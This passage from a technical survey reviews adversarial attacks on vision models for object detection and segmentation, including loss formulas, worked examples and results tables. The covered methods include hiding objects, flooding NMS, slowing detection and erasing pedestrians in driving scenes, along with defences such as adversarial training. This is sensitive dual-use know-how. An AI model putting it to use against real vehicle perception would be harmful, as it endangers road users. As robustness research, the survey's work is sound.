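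However, a successful digital attack doesn't show that a printed version would work. Most digital attacks make tiny changes to every pixel, including the sky and the road, which nobody can do with a sticker.

### An attack on every proposal at once

In March 2017, four months before the first Illinois paper, Xie, Wang and colleagues published a digital attack on Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They also used their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation, against segmentation models.

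The algorithm treats each region proposal as a small classification task of its own. Let t₁ to t_N be the proposals that cover objects in the image X. Each proposal tₙ has a correct class lₙ and a wrong class l′ₙ, which the attacker picks by shuffling the list of classes once per image. The algorithm minimises

L = Σₙ [f(X, tₙ, lₙ) − f(X, tₙ, l′ₙ)]

where f is the score a class receives before the network turns scores into probabilities. Each term is the lead of the correct class over the chosen wrong one.

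At each step, the software considers only the active proposals, the ones that the detector still labels correctly. It adds up their gradients,

r = Σ over active proposals of [∇f(X, tₙ, l′ₙ) − ∇f(X, tₙ, lₙ)]

and rescales the sum to r′ = 0.5 · r / max|r|. The pixel value that changes most therefore moves by exactly 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. The software adds r′ to the image and repeats until no active proposals remain or it has taken 150 steps.

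Here is one step with invented numbers. The image has only three pixel values, two proposals cover the same stop sign, and the false label is "person":

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign score | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Person score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Lead of the correct class | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Gradient of person score minus stop-sign score | (2, −1, 0) | (1, 1, −1) |

Both proposals are active, so L is 3.2 and the gradients add up to (3, 0, −1). The largest entry is 3, and rescaling gives a step of (0.5, 0, −0.17). If the scores respond linearly, A's lead shrinks by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, to 2.0. B's lead shrinks by 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67, to −0.47, so the detector now labels B a person. The next step uses A's gradient alone, and two such steps are enough to make the detector label A a person too. In a real image, a later step can undo an earlier success, which makes the proposal active again.

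Faster R-CNN computes new proposals for the altered image and may label those correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore made the proposals denser by raising the IoU at which the first stage deletes overlapping ones from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Almost any box the detector might propose then lies within a few pixels of one already attacked, and they expected the errors to carry over to such neighbours. From the larger set they kept the proposals that overlapped a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and gave its class a confidence above 0.1. Although redundant proposals are supposed to protect Faster R-CNN, making them denser strengthened the attack, but it needed more steps.

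They tested four versions of the detector on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public collection with 20 object classes. The table gives the mAP in per cent:

| Feature network and training data | Clean | Attacked | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 58.7 | 3.6 | 58.3 |
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.1 | 2.0 | 60.9 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.1 | 5.9 | 68.7 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.1 | 3.4 | 72.0 |

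For the last column, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. The shuffled perturbations lowered the detectors' scores by less than half a point. The attack therefore depends on the perturbation's pattern, and random noise of the same strength has little effect on the detectors.

The attack took an average of 47 steps against the ZFNet detector and 41 against the VGG-16 detector, both trained on VOC 2007, and it failed to converge on fewer than 1 per cent of images. The typical change was less than one brightness level out of 255. A file that stores only whole levels would round much of this away, and a printer or camera would lose nearly all of it. So by March 2017 there was good evidence that a detector's boxes don't protect it from an attacker who controls the pixels, but none about printed patterns.

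### Proposals without labels

Dense Adversary Generation attacks the labels that the second stage gives to proposals. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the first stage instead, reasoning that the second has nothing useful to label if it receives no good proposals. Their loss ignores object classes altogether:

L = Σⱼ zⱼ log sⱼ + Σⱼ zⱼ [(Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)²]

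Here sⱼ is the objectness score of proposal j, and the four Δ values shift and resize its anchor to fit the object. The indicator zⱼ is 1 if the score is above 0.4 and the proposal overlaps a true object with an IoU above 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The constant τ is 100,000.

Minimising the first sum lowers the objectness scores, but it acts weakly on the proposals with the highest scores, which matter most. The gradient of log s with respect to the score before its conversion to a probability is 1 − s. This gradient is only 0.01 for a proposal with an objectness of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for one with an objectness of 0.5.

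The second sum misplaces the boxes. In Faster R-CNN, a Δx of 1 moves a box sideways by the full width of its anchor, so no box's Δx can get anywhere near 100,000. The constant instead pushes boxes to the right and downwards and makes them larger. A shift of half a width is enough to put a box well off its object. The gradient is about 200,000 for each Δ value, compared with at most 1 for each objectness score, so with these published settings the attack probably works almost entirely by misplacing boxes.

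Li and colleagues limited the perturbation by keeping the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, above 30 decibels. At 30 decibels the mean squared error is 255² / 1,000 = 65, so a typical change is about 8 brightness levels. They attacked five versions of Faster R-CNN on 3,000 COCO photographs. At an IoU of 0.5, the mAP fell from 59.2 to 5.1 per cent for the version with VGG-16 and from 64.8 to 17.3 per cent for the one with ResNet-152, with the other three in between. Random noise lowered every version's mAP by less than one point.

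Li and colleagues attributed the damage to the first stage, but both stages of Faster R-CNN use the same image features, so a perturbation that disturbs the proposals may also disturb the labels. Scrambling the objectness scores alone would probably have done less harm, since Faster R-CNN kept much of its accuracy when Ren's group picked proposals at random. Redundant proposals help when good boxes are ranked poorly, but not when the boxes or the features are wrong.

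### Objectness scores in single-pass detectors

In YOLO, the corresponding target is the box confidence. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked it in *TOG*, short for "targeted objectness gradient", by adapting the detector's training procedure. TOG keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image until the output matches labels the attacker has chosen, whereas training adjusts the weights until the output for a fixed image matches the correct labels.

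For a hiding attack, the attacker labels the image as empty. Three of the four parts of YOLOv3's training loss then vanish, because they apply only to boxes that should contain an object. Apart from a constant factor, what remains is

L = −Σᵢ log(1 − Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the confidence of box i and the sum runs over all boxes. A box with a confidence of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with 0.1 adds 0.11. The gradient with respect to the underlying score is C itself, so the most confident boxes get the strongest push, the reverse of what happens in the first sum of the proposal attack.

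The large number of boxes a detector produces gives it little protection, because the attacker has to suppress only the few that respond to an object. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 boxes for an image of 416 by 416 pixels, but nearly all of them already have a confidence close to zero and barely affect the loss. Limberg's group counted at most four positions that respond to each object in YOLOv4.

To make a detector report objects that aren't there, TOG maximises the training loss against the original detections. A later formulation in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) takes the gradient for this attack from the objectness part of the loss. To make the detector mislabel objects, TOG keeps the original boxes as its target but replaces each class, for example with the one the detector scored as least likely.

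Every attack could change a pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 8 brightness levels out of 255, and took no more than ten steps. The table shows the mAP in per cent:

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Hiding | Creation | Mislabelling (least likely class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| SSD, 300 × 300 pixels, VOC | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
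| SSD, 512 × 512 pixels, VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 |

SSD kept more of its accuracy than YOLOv3 under the hiding attack. This may be because SSD has no separate objectness score and treats "background" as another class, so a method built around objectness works less well against it. But SSD isn't more robust in general, since the mislabelling attack reduced its accuracy to below 1 per cent.

These scores don't show whether it is easier to hide real objects or create false ones, because both can bring the score to zero or close to it. A detector that finds no objects has zero recall, and one that finds every real object but ranks hundreds of false ones above them has very low precision. The scores do show that hiding every object in an image takes only ten small steps. The argument that hiding is hard because every box must fail is much weaker when the attacker can adjust each picture individually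 than for a sign that a car sees from many distances.

### Turning non-maximum suppression against the detector

NMS deletes a box only if it overlaps a higher-scoring one. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) exploits this rule by shrinking the boxes. NMS normally deletes one of two boxes that are 100 pixels wide and offset by 10 pixels. If both shrink to 8 pixels wide around the same centres, they no longer overlap, and NMS keeps both. The detector's output then fills with tiny false boxes, even though NMS has applied its rule correctly.

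The Daedalus attack minimises the average, over the boxes of the classes it targets, of

(score − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

The first term raises the score so that the box passes the confidence threshold, and the second shrinks the box. Wang's team also tried minimising the IoU of every pair of boxes directly. YOLOv3's 10,647 boxes form about 57 million pairs, and this version took an average of 2,376 seconds per image, compared with 1,337 for the simpler loss. It was also less reliable when the attack had to reduce its loss by 70 per cent, succeeding on two of ten images, compared with seven for the simpler version.

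The group tested the attack on YOLOv3 with only ten images at most attack strengths and 100 at two of them. Even at the weakest setting, at least 90 per cent of the reported boxes were false, and at stronger settings the share reached up to 99.9 per cent. The mAP fell from 45–59 per cent to at most 17.8 per cent, and to zero at all but the weakest settings.

The size of the perturbation is harder to read from the published numbers. The average reaches 14,391 for the strongest attack, but the Euclidean distance between two images of 416 by 416 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 721, so the figures are probably squared distances. If so, the typical change was about 3.5 brightness levels out of 255 when the loss had to fall by 30 per cent, and about 42, which anyone would notice, when it had to fall by 90 per cent.

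Wang and colleagues found on one test image that the false boxes also remained under Soft-NMS, a variant of NMS that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. This is expected because the false boxes don't overlap, and both methods act only on boxes that do. The group also reported that printed posters could trigger the effect in an indoor scene, so the weakness isn't confined to digital images.

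Many surviving boxes also slow the detector down. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) used this effect in a latency attack. They computed one perturbation that works on any image and floods NMS with phantom objects, while the detector continues to find the real ones. Because the real detections remain, the attack can go unnoticed for longer than one that makes objects disappear.

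*Overload* (2023) found that the running time of NMS on a graphics processor depends mainly on how many objects reach it. A simple implementation compares every pair of boxes, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 boxes and about 57 million for 10,647. Graphics processors make many comparisons at once, so the delay grows far more slowly than the number of comparisons. It can still matter in traffic, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in a tenth of a second.

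Capping the number of boxes that enter NMS would limit the delay, but high-scoring phantom boxes could then displace those around real objects. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) instead trains detectors to withstand latency attacks. It is less clear how much such attacks affect a complete driving system. *Overload* lists the effect on later processing and attacks without access to the model as open questions.

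### Attention in transformer detectors

DETR's structure removes one weakness, since it has no NMS step for an attacker to flood and its 100 slots limit it to reporting 100 objects. Its matching algorithm runs only during training, so an attacker who alters images at run time can't disrupt it. However, the classes and boxes that the slots output still depend on the image.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) adapts three standard attacks on classifiers to four versions of DETR. The attacks are the single gradient-sign step, projected gradient descent, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that still causes an error. The paper finds DETR about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors.

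They also designed an attack specifically for DETR. Its decoder has several layers, each of which refines the output of the one before, and training grades the boxes and classes from every layer as well as the final ones. After one small initial step, the attack minimises

ω₁‖x′ − x‖² + ω₂ L_class + ω₃ L_box + ω₄ L_IoU

The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x, the second favours wrong classes, and the other two reward boxes that lie far from the true object or overlap it poorly. Nazeri and colleagues sum the two box terms over all the decoder layers, so the attack disturbs the early box predictions as well as the final ones.

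*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacks the encoder, one stage earlier. For each position in the image, the encoder scores every other position and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It then updates the position with a weighted average of information from the others. The attack selects the positions inside detected objects and tries to replace their scores.

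Suppose a position on a stop sign gives four positions the scores 4, 1, 0 and 0 (again invented). The attention weights are then 92, 5, 2 and 2 per cent, after rounding. The dispersion version of the attack sets every target score to 0, which makes each weight 25 per cent, so the encoder mixes in the same average for every position on the sign. The re-ranking version subtracts each score from the highest one. The targets become 0, 3, 4 and 4, and the weights 1, 15, 42 and 42 per cent, so the position that had the largest weight contributes almost nothing. Of the other two versions, one shuffles the scores and the other moves the highest score to the position that had the smallest weight.

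The attack changes the image to minimise the average of

(1/S) Σₛ [Z(x + δ)ₛ − Z*ₛ]²

over the selected positions and over the encoder's parallel sets of attention weights. Z stands for the actual scores, Z* for the target scores, and S for the number of positions. For the dispersion example, the starting value is (16 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 4.25. The loss contains nothing about boxes or classes.

With changes of at most 8 brightness levels and ten steps, the attack cut DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97 per cent. Under the same limits, the strongest earlier attack left DETR's mAP about four times as high. The mAP of DINO, a newer transformer detector, fell from 56.8 to 1.44 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent under the best earlier attack. All four versions of the attack brought DETR's mAP below 3 per cent.

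Because attacks on four such different targets succeeded, Jayasundara and colleagues concluded that the weakness lies in attention itself. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation. An attacker can change the attention scores only by changing the image features that enter the encoder, and large enough changes to those features might ruin detection whatever happens to attention. Altering the attention weights directly, without changing the features, would help show which explanation is right.

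Attention also lets a pattern affect objects that it doesn't touch. Jayasundara's group describes an earlier attack, Attention-Fool, in which a visible patch draws the attention of nearly all positions, and Nazeri's group notes that it severely degraded DETR. DINO uses a different kind of attention, in which each position reads only a few sampled points. This blocked Attention-Fool, because a single patch could not capture the attention of every position. Attackers then got past the new design with a pair of patches, one to redirect the sampling points of nearby positions and one to receive them.

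Patches without this kind of optimisation seem to do much less harm. Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, placed adversarial stickers at random in 128 COCO photographs. DETR scored an mAP of 51.2 per cent, between Faster R-CNN at 49.5 and YOLOv5 at 54.8. A sticker that overlapped no object did not affect the other detections. Without scores for the same photographs before the attack, it is unclear which detector lost the most accuracy.

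### Training detectors on attacked images

Since the usual detector designs offer so little protection, some researchers have tried to change the training instead. In adversarial training, the software attacks each training image and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked version:

min over θ of the average over images x of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. For a detector, L includes errors in both class and box position. In 2019, Zhang and Wang proposed a version whose attack targets whichever of these two errors is currently larger for each object.

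A defence can look strong simply because it was tested with a weak attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the model's errors. It also reports that researchers circumvented several defences soon after a 2018 machine-learning conference accepted them. A fair test therefore has to be adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence and computes gradients through the complete defended model.

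Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested three earlier defences, including Zhang and Wang's, using an attack with smaller steps. The original evaluations had used steps as large as the limit ε. If ε and the step size are both 8 levels, a pixel value that starts unchanged can only end up 8 levels darker, unchanged or 8 levels brighter. Li's team used 20 steps of 2 levels, which let the attack reach values in between.

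One of the defences used an extra network to recognise attacked images, and its developers had reported an average precision of 41.5 per cent under attack. With the smaller steps, its average precision fell to 0.7 per cent, below the 1.3 per cent of the same detector without any defence. The extra network had responded only to large changes.

Zhang and Wang's method did much better, though no better than ordinary adversarial training. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN on VOC as average precision at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over classes:

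| Training | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Zhang and Wang's method, robust backbone | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The last two rows show the effect of changing the backbone, the network that extracts image features. Developers normally train it as a classifier on ImageNet before building a detector around it. Li and colleagues started with a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet and changed it only slowly while training the whole detector. This raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Freezing the robust backbone and training only the other parts gave 30.0 per cent under the attack on classes, so most of the gain came from the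 backbone. Training ten times longer with an ordinary backbone still gave worse results.

Adversarial training still greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. On COCO, with ε at 4 levels, adversarial training with a robust ResNet-50 backbone raised Faster R-CNN's accuracy under attack from 0.1 to 25.5 per cent but lowered its clean accuracy from 62.2 to 49.3 per cent. The group's best version, with a newer backbone and a smaller detection part, reached 33.3 per cent under attack and 56.5 per cent on clean images. All these attacks used the detector's full gradients, so gradient masking probably does not explain the gains, but a stronger attack could still reduce accuracy further.

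The detectors did worst on small objects. For the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN, adversarial training lowered the clean score for small objects from 24.3 to 15.0 per cent, and the attack reduced it to 5.6. These scores use the stricter measure, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. With the camera from the earlier distance table, a stop sign is that small beyond about 24 m, and a fast car needs to detect it from farther away than that.

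These results are also weak evidence about stickers, because Li's detectors learned to tolerate changes of a few brightness levels anywhere in the image, whereas a sticker can change a small region by any amount.

### How much the design matters

Comparing detectors across these studies is difficult because their datasets, limits and attacks differ. But the COCO experiments by Li's group applied the same attacks, with ε at 4 levels, to three designs with the same type of backbone. FCOS is a single-pass detector without anchors, and DN-DETR is a version of DETR that trains faster. The table again gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5:

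| | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Standard training, attack on classes | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Standard training, attack on box positions | 0.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Robust ResNet-50 backbone, attack on classes | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T backbone, attack on classes | 32.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

With standard training, none of the three designs keeps more than 1.4 per cent accuracy under the attack on classes. The differences between them are slightly larger when the attack targets box positions, but an attacker can choose whichever attack works better. After adversarial training, switching to a newer backbone raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 7 points, while the three designs differed by at most 2.5 points with the same backbone. The newer backbone was also more accurate under attack as an ImageNet classifier, so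 much of a detector's robustness seems to carry over from classification rather than come from the way it handles boxes.

A detector's structure makes attacks harder in some ways. Dense Adversary Generation had to cover thousands of proposals instead of a few hundred, and attacks that depend on NMS can't be used on DETR, which has none. But the attack on classes in Li's comparison needs no special method for each design, since it only follows the gradient of the detector's own classification loss.

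A detector's design may matter more when one perturbation has to work on many images, as a printed pattern has to work in many views. Chow and colleagues also computed a universal version of their hiding attack, which applies the same perturbation to every image, again with a limit of 8 levels. It left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 14.2 per cent on VOC, compared with 0.3 per cent when they adjusted the perturbation to each image. SSD kept 31.8 per cent with an input of 300 by 300 pixels and 46.2 per cent with 512 by 512. The 14-point gap between the two versions of SSD suggests that input size explains part of the difference between the detectors, and YOLOv3 and SSD also have different backbones.

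The digital results give little support to the Illinois group's claim that box prediction acts as a natural defence. In a fixed image, changing pixels by a few brightness levels defeats detectors whether they use proposals, grids or slots.

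## Is segmentation harder to attack than detection?

A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a class, such as "road" or "person". It has no box proposals or non-maximum suppression, the parts that were supposed to protect a detector. A driving system can run both models on the same camera image. If segmentation were much harder to attack, it could reveal a pedestrian or a sign that an attack had hidden from the detector.

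Researchers disagree about whether segmentation is harder to attack than detection, but their claims concern different attacks. Xie and colleagues attacked both kinds of model by changing every pixel rather than adding a patch. They reported that detectors were harder to attack, because an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes. A later survey, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), reports that patches do not easily corrupt segmentation, in contrast to classification and detection.

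### Half a million labels at once

Cityscapes is a public collection of street scenes filmed from cars, with 19 labelled classes. Researchers often shrink its pictures to 1,024 by 512 pixels. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so it outputs 524,288 labels for each picture. To hide a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 pixels tall, an attacker has to change up to 2,400 of them. The model has no single score for the whole pedestrian like the box confidence in YOLO.

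An attacker cannot change a segmentation model's pixel labels one by one, because the model computes each label from a wide region around the pixel, called its receptive field. If this region is 400 pixels wide, the regions of two neighbouring pixels share 399 of their 400 columns, so nearly every change that affects one label also affects the other. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) argues that this probably leaves an attacker fewer usable perturbations than there are against a classifier. But the overlap can also help the attacker. Neighbouring pixels on a pedestrian have the same true class and similar surroundings, so one change may push many of their labels toward a wrong class at once.

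### Pixels that are already wrong

The obvious attack averages the loss over all N pixels and raises it step by step:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the negative log of the probability the model gives to pixel i's true class. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *SegPGD* that L can keep rising without any more labels becoming wrong, because a pixel's loss keeps growing after its label has changed. The pixels that are already wrong have the largest losses and tend to dominate the gradient.

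The effect appears in an invented example with two classes and four pixels, where the attacker can raise or lower one image value. Raising it by one unit reduces the true class's score lead over the other class by one unit at pixel A and increases it by one unit at pixels B, C and D.

| | Pixel A | Pixels B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Current label | Wrong | Correct |
| Probability of the true class | 0.05 | 0.9 each |
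| Change in loss per unit increase | +0.95 | −0.1 each |

The changes add up to 0.95 − 0.3 = +0.65, so the attack raises the value. This moves A, which was already wrong, further from being correct, and makes the correct labels of B, C and D more secure.

SegPGD gives the two groups of pixels different weights:

L = ((1 − λ)/N) Σ over correct pixels of Lᵢ + (λ/N) Σ over wrong pixels of Lᵢ

At step t of T, the weight λ is (t − 1)/(2T). It starts at zero, so the first step in the example considers only B, C and D and lowers the value, which moves all three towards an error. Lowering it also pushes A back towards its correct label. The weight grows over the run because A could become correct again if the attack always ignored wrong pixels. In a run of 100 steps, λ reaches 0.25 at step 51 and 0.495 at the last step, where the attack treats all pixels almost equally. Gu and colleagues describe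 Dense Adversary Generation, Xie's algorithm, as roughly the special case in which λ stays at zero.

Metzen's group had addressed a similar conflict in attacks that make the model give each pixel a label the attacker chose. Their loss excludes a pixel once the model predicts that label with a probability above 0.75, which leaves some margin before the label can change back. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) weights pixels by uncertainty instead.

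### How far accuracy falls

The usual score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the IoU between the predicted and true regions of a class, averaged over all classes.

Xie and colleagues tested fully convolutional networks (FCNs), an early segmentation design, on 736 photographs from PASCAL VOC. Their attack cut the mIoU from 48.0 to 4.0 per cent with an AlexNet backbone and from 65.5 to 4.1 per cent with a VGG-16 backbone. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell by about as much in the same study.

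Their numbers only partly support their claim that detectors are harder to attack. The attack needed an average of 32 steps against the AlexNet segmentation model, fewer than against either detector. But when both models used a VGG-16 backbone, it needed 54 steps against the segmentation model and 41 against the detector, and the typical change to the image was nearly twice as large for segmentation. The attack on segmentation also left out all pixels whose true class was "background", which made the task easier.

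Gu's group later attacked PSPNet, a more accurate segmentation model, and adversarially trained versions of it. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes in per cent. The test attack is ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) with a limit of 8 brightness levels.

| Training | Clean | 10 attack steps | 100 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps of PGD | 71.3 | 28.8 | 4.0 |
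| Adversarial, 3 steps of SegPGD | 71.0 | 33.5 | 13.0 |
| Adversarial, 7 steps of PGD | 69.9 | 26.0 | 22.8 |
| Adversarial, 7 steps of SegPGD | 70.2 | 27.1 | 23.1 |

Ten attack steps are enough to ruin the standard segmentation model's predictions. Chow's group needed the same number of steps, under the same limit on perturbation size, to ruin YOLOv3's. Predicting half a million pixel labels therefore doesn't protect a model any better than predicting 10,647 boxes.

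The number of steps matters more for the adversarially trained models. The model in the second row scores 28.8 per cent after ten steps but only 4.0 after a hundred. Gu and colleagues conclude that attacks on segmentation generally need many steps. In this table, though, the large drop after the tenth step mainly affects models trained against three-step attacks. Those trained against seven-step attacks lose only 3 or 4 points between the tenth step and the hundredth.

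The benefit of training with SegPGD also varies. On Cityscapes, it raised the score after 100 attack steps by 9 points with three-step training, but by only 0.3 with seven-step training. On VOC, PSPNet gained 0.6 points with three steps and 2.3 with seven.

### One perturbation that hides every pedestrian

These attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a car's camera may record 20 frames per second, which would leave an attacker 50 milliseconds to compute each perturbation. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is the same for every frame.

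Metzen and colleagues computed one that removes pedestrians and is meant to leave the rest of the output alone. To build the target, their software takes the model's own output and gives each "person" pixel the label of the nearest pixel that is not a person, so that road or wall fills the gap. The loss weights the two kinds of pixel separately:

L = (1/N) [ω Σ over person pixels of Lᵢ + (1 − ω) Σ over other pixels of Lᵢ]

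Pedestrians take up a small part of a street scene. With equal weights, the attack concentrated on preserving the background and hid only 41 per cent of the pedestrian pixels. With ω at 0.9999, it hid 92 per cent. The group optimised the perturbation on 1,700 pictures for 60 steps and tested it on pictures it had not used:

| Largest change in brightness levels | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other labels as intended |
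|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 87% |

The percentages refer to pixels rather than people. If the attack fails on 8 per cent of each pedestrian's pixels, about 190 of the 2,400 in the earlier example would still be labelled "person", perhaps enough for driving software to react. The average could also be the same if the attack hid most pedestrians completely and left a few clearly detectable. The attack also damaged the background, changing about one in seven of the other labels at a limit of 10. Metzen's group acknowledged that the output looked patchy enough to make a person suspicious on closer inspection.

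The perturbation also hid 84.5 per cent of the pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another set of street scenes. The group had made a different universal perturbation that forces its FCN to output one fixed street scene whatever the camera sees. This attack transferred only partly to another model, PSPNet. It cut the mIoU from 75.8 to 8.8 per cent, but the output hardly resembled the chosen scene. An attacker may therefore be able to disrupt an unknown model without being able to erase only the pedestrians.

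### Different scales, different results

Some segmentation designs looked more robust than others. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) compared eight architectures by the share of clean accuracy each kept under attack. Models with a ResNet backbone, which has shortcut connections between layers, generally did better than those with VGG-16. Model size mattered little. E-Net, with 1.5 MB of weights, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, with 513 MB. PSPNet was the most accurate on clean images but not the most robust.

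That was DeepLab v2 in a version that processes each image at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. To find out why, the researchers made perturbations at one scale and tested them at another. The table gives the percentage of clean accuracy that remained after an iterated attack with a limit of 8 levels:

| Tested at | Made at 50% | Made at 100% | Made at all three scales |
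|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| All three scales | 99.6 | 91.9 | 21.5 |

A perturbation made for the full-size image does almost no harm once the image shrinks by half. Arnab and colleagues link this to the Illinois group's July 2017 tests, in which patterns made for one distance failed at another. The last column shows that a perturbation optimised for all three scales works at each of them, and the same approach worked for printed signs. Against an attacker who knows the design, processing several scales raises the remaining accuracy only from 15.5 to 21.5 per cent. An FCN with a ResNet backbone kept 26.4 per cent under the iterated attack, so DeepLab's lead depends on the test. These attacks took only ten steps, and longer ones might change the ranking again.

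Processing the images before they reached the model gave a similar result. Recompressing the attacked images as JPEG files raised DeepLab's score from 15.5 to 47.7 per cent, but the score fell to 19.7 when the attacker averaged the gradient over random compression levels, as in EOT. Blurring the images instead gave a score of 43.5 per cent, which fell to 18.4 when the attacker allowed for the blurring.

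Another apparent defence was a conditional random field, a processing stage that encourages similar neighbouring pixels to take the same label. It made an FCN much more resistant to untargeted attacks, but through a form of gradient masking rather than through smoothing. The extra stage made the output more confident, which shrinks the loss and weakens the gradient that the attack follows. Arnab's group bypassed it in two ways, by targeting the least likely class and by computing the perturbation on the same network without the extra stage.

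### Perturbations made for the other task

If detection and segmentation require different perturbations, an attacker who fools the detector may leave the segmentation intact. Early evidence suggested that whether a perturbation transfers between models depends more on a shared backbone than on a shared task. Xie and colleagues made perturbations against a Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG-16 backbone, which lowered the mIoU of an FCN segmentation model with the same backbone from 54.9 to 43.1 per cent. Perturbations made against an FCN with an AlexNet backbone lowered it only to 54.1 per cent.

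Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the comparison with newer models, using six detectors and five instance segmentation models. Instance segmentation models outline each object separately instead of labelling every pixel of the scene. They attacked all 11 models on 1,000 pictures from the driving dataset BDD100k, with 40 steps and a limit of 16 levels. The table shows the mAP of four models. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN with outlines, Mask2Former is a transformer, and Swin-T is a transformer backbone.

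| Perturbation made against | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 31.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 18.4 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 8.8 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 24.7 | 22.4 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

Perturbations made against Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone left Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone, with 8 per cent of its accuracy. Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone, which does the same task as the attacked model, kept 53 per cent. But perturbations do not always transfer well between models that share a backbone. Those made against Mask2Former, which also uses Swin-T, left the Swin-T detector with 70 per cent of its accuracy, perhaps because the rest of the two models differs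 so much.

With ResNet-50, the attack transferred better from detection to segmentation than the other way. Perturbations made against Faster R-CNN left Mask R-CNN with 8 per cent of its accuracy, while those made against Mask R-CNN left Faster R-CNN with 29 per cent. This could mean that segmentation is easier to attack, or it could reflect differences in training data and initial accuracy. BDD100k has only 7,000 training images for instance segmentation, compared with 70,000 for detection, and the segmentation models were less accurate to begin with. Transfer also needs fairly strong perturbations. When the limit was 4 levels instead of 16, perturbations made against Faster R-CNN lowered Mask R-CNN's mAP only from 19.8 to 13.4.

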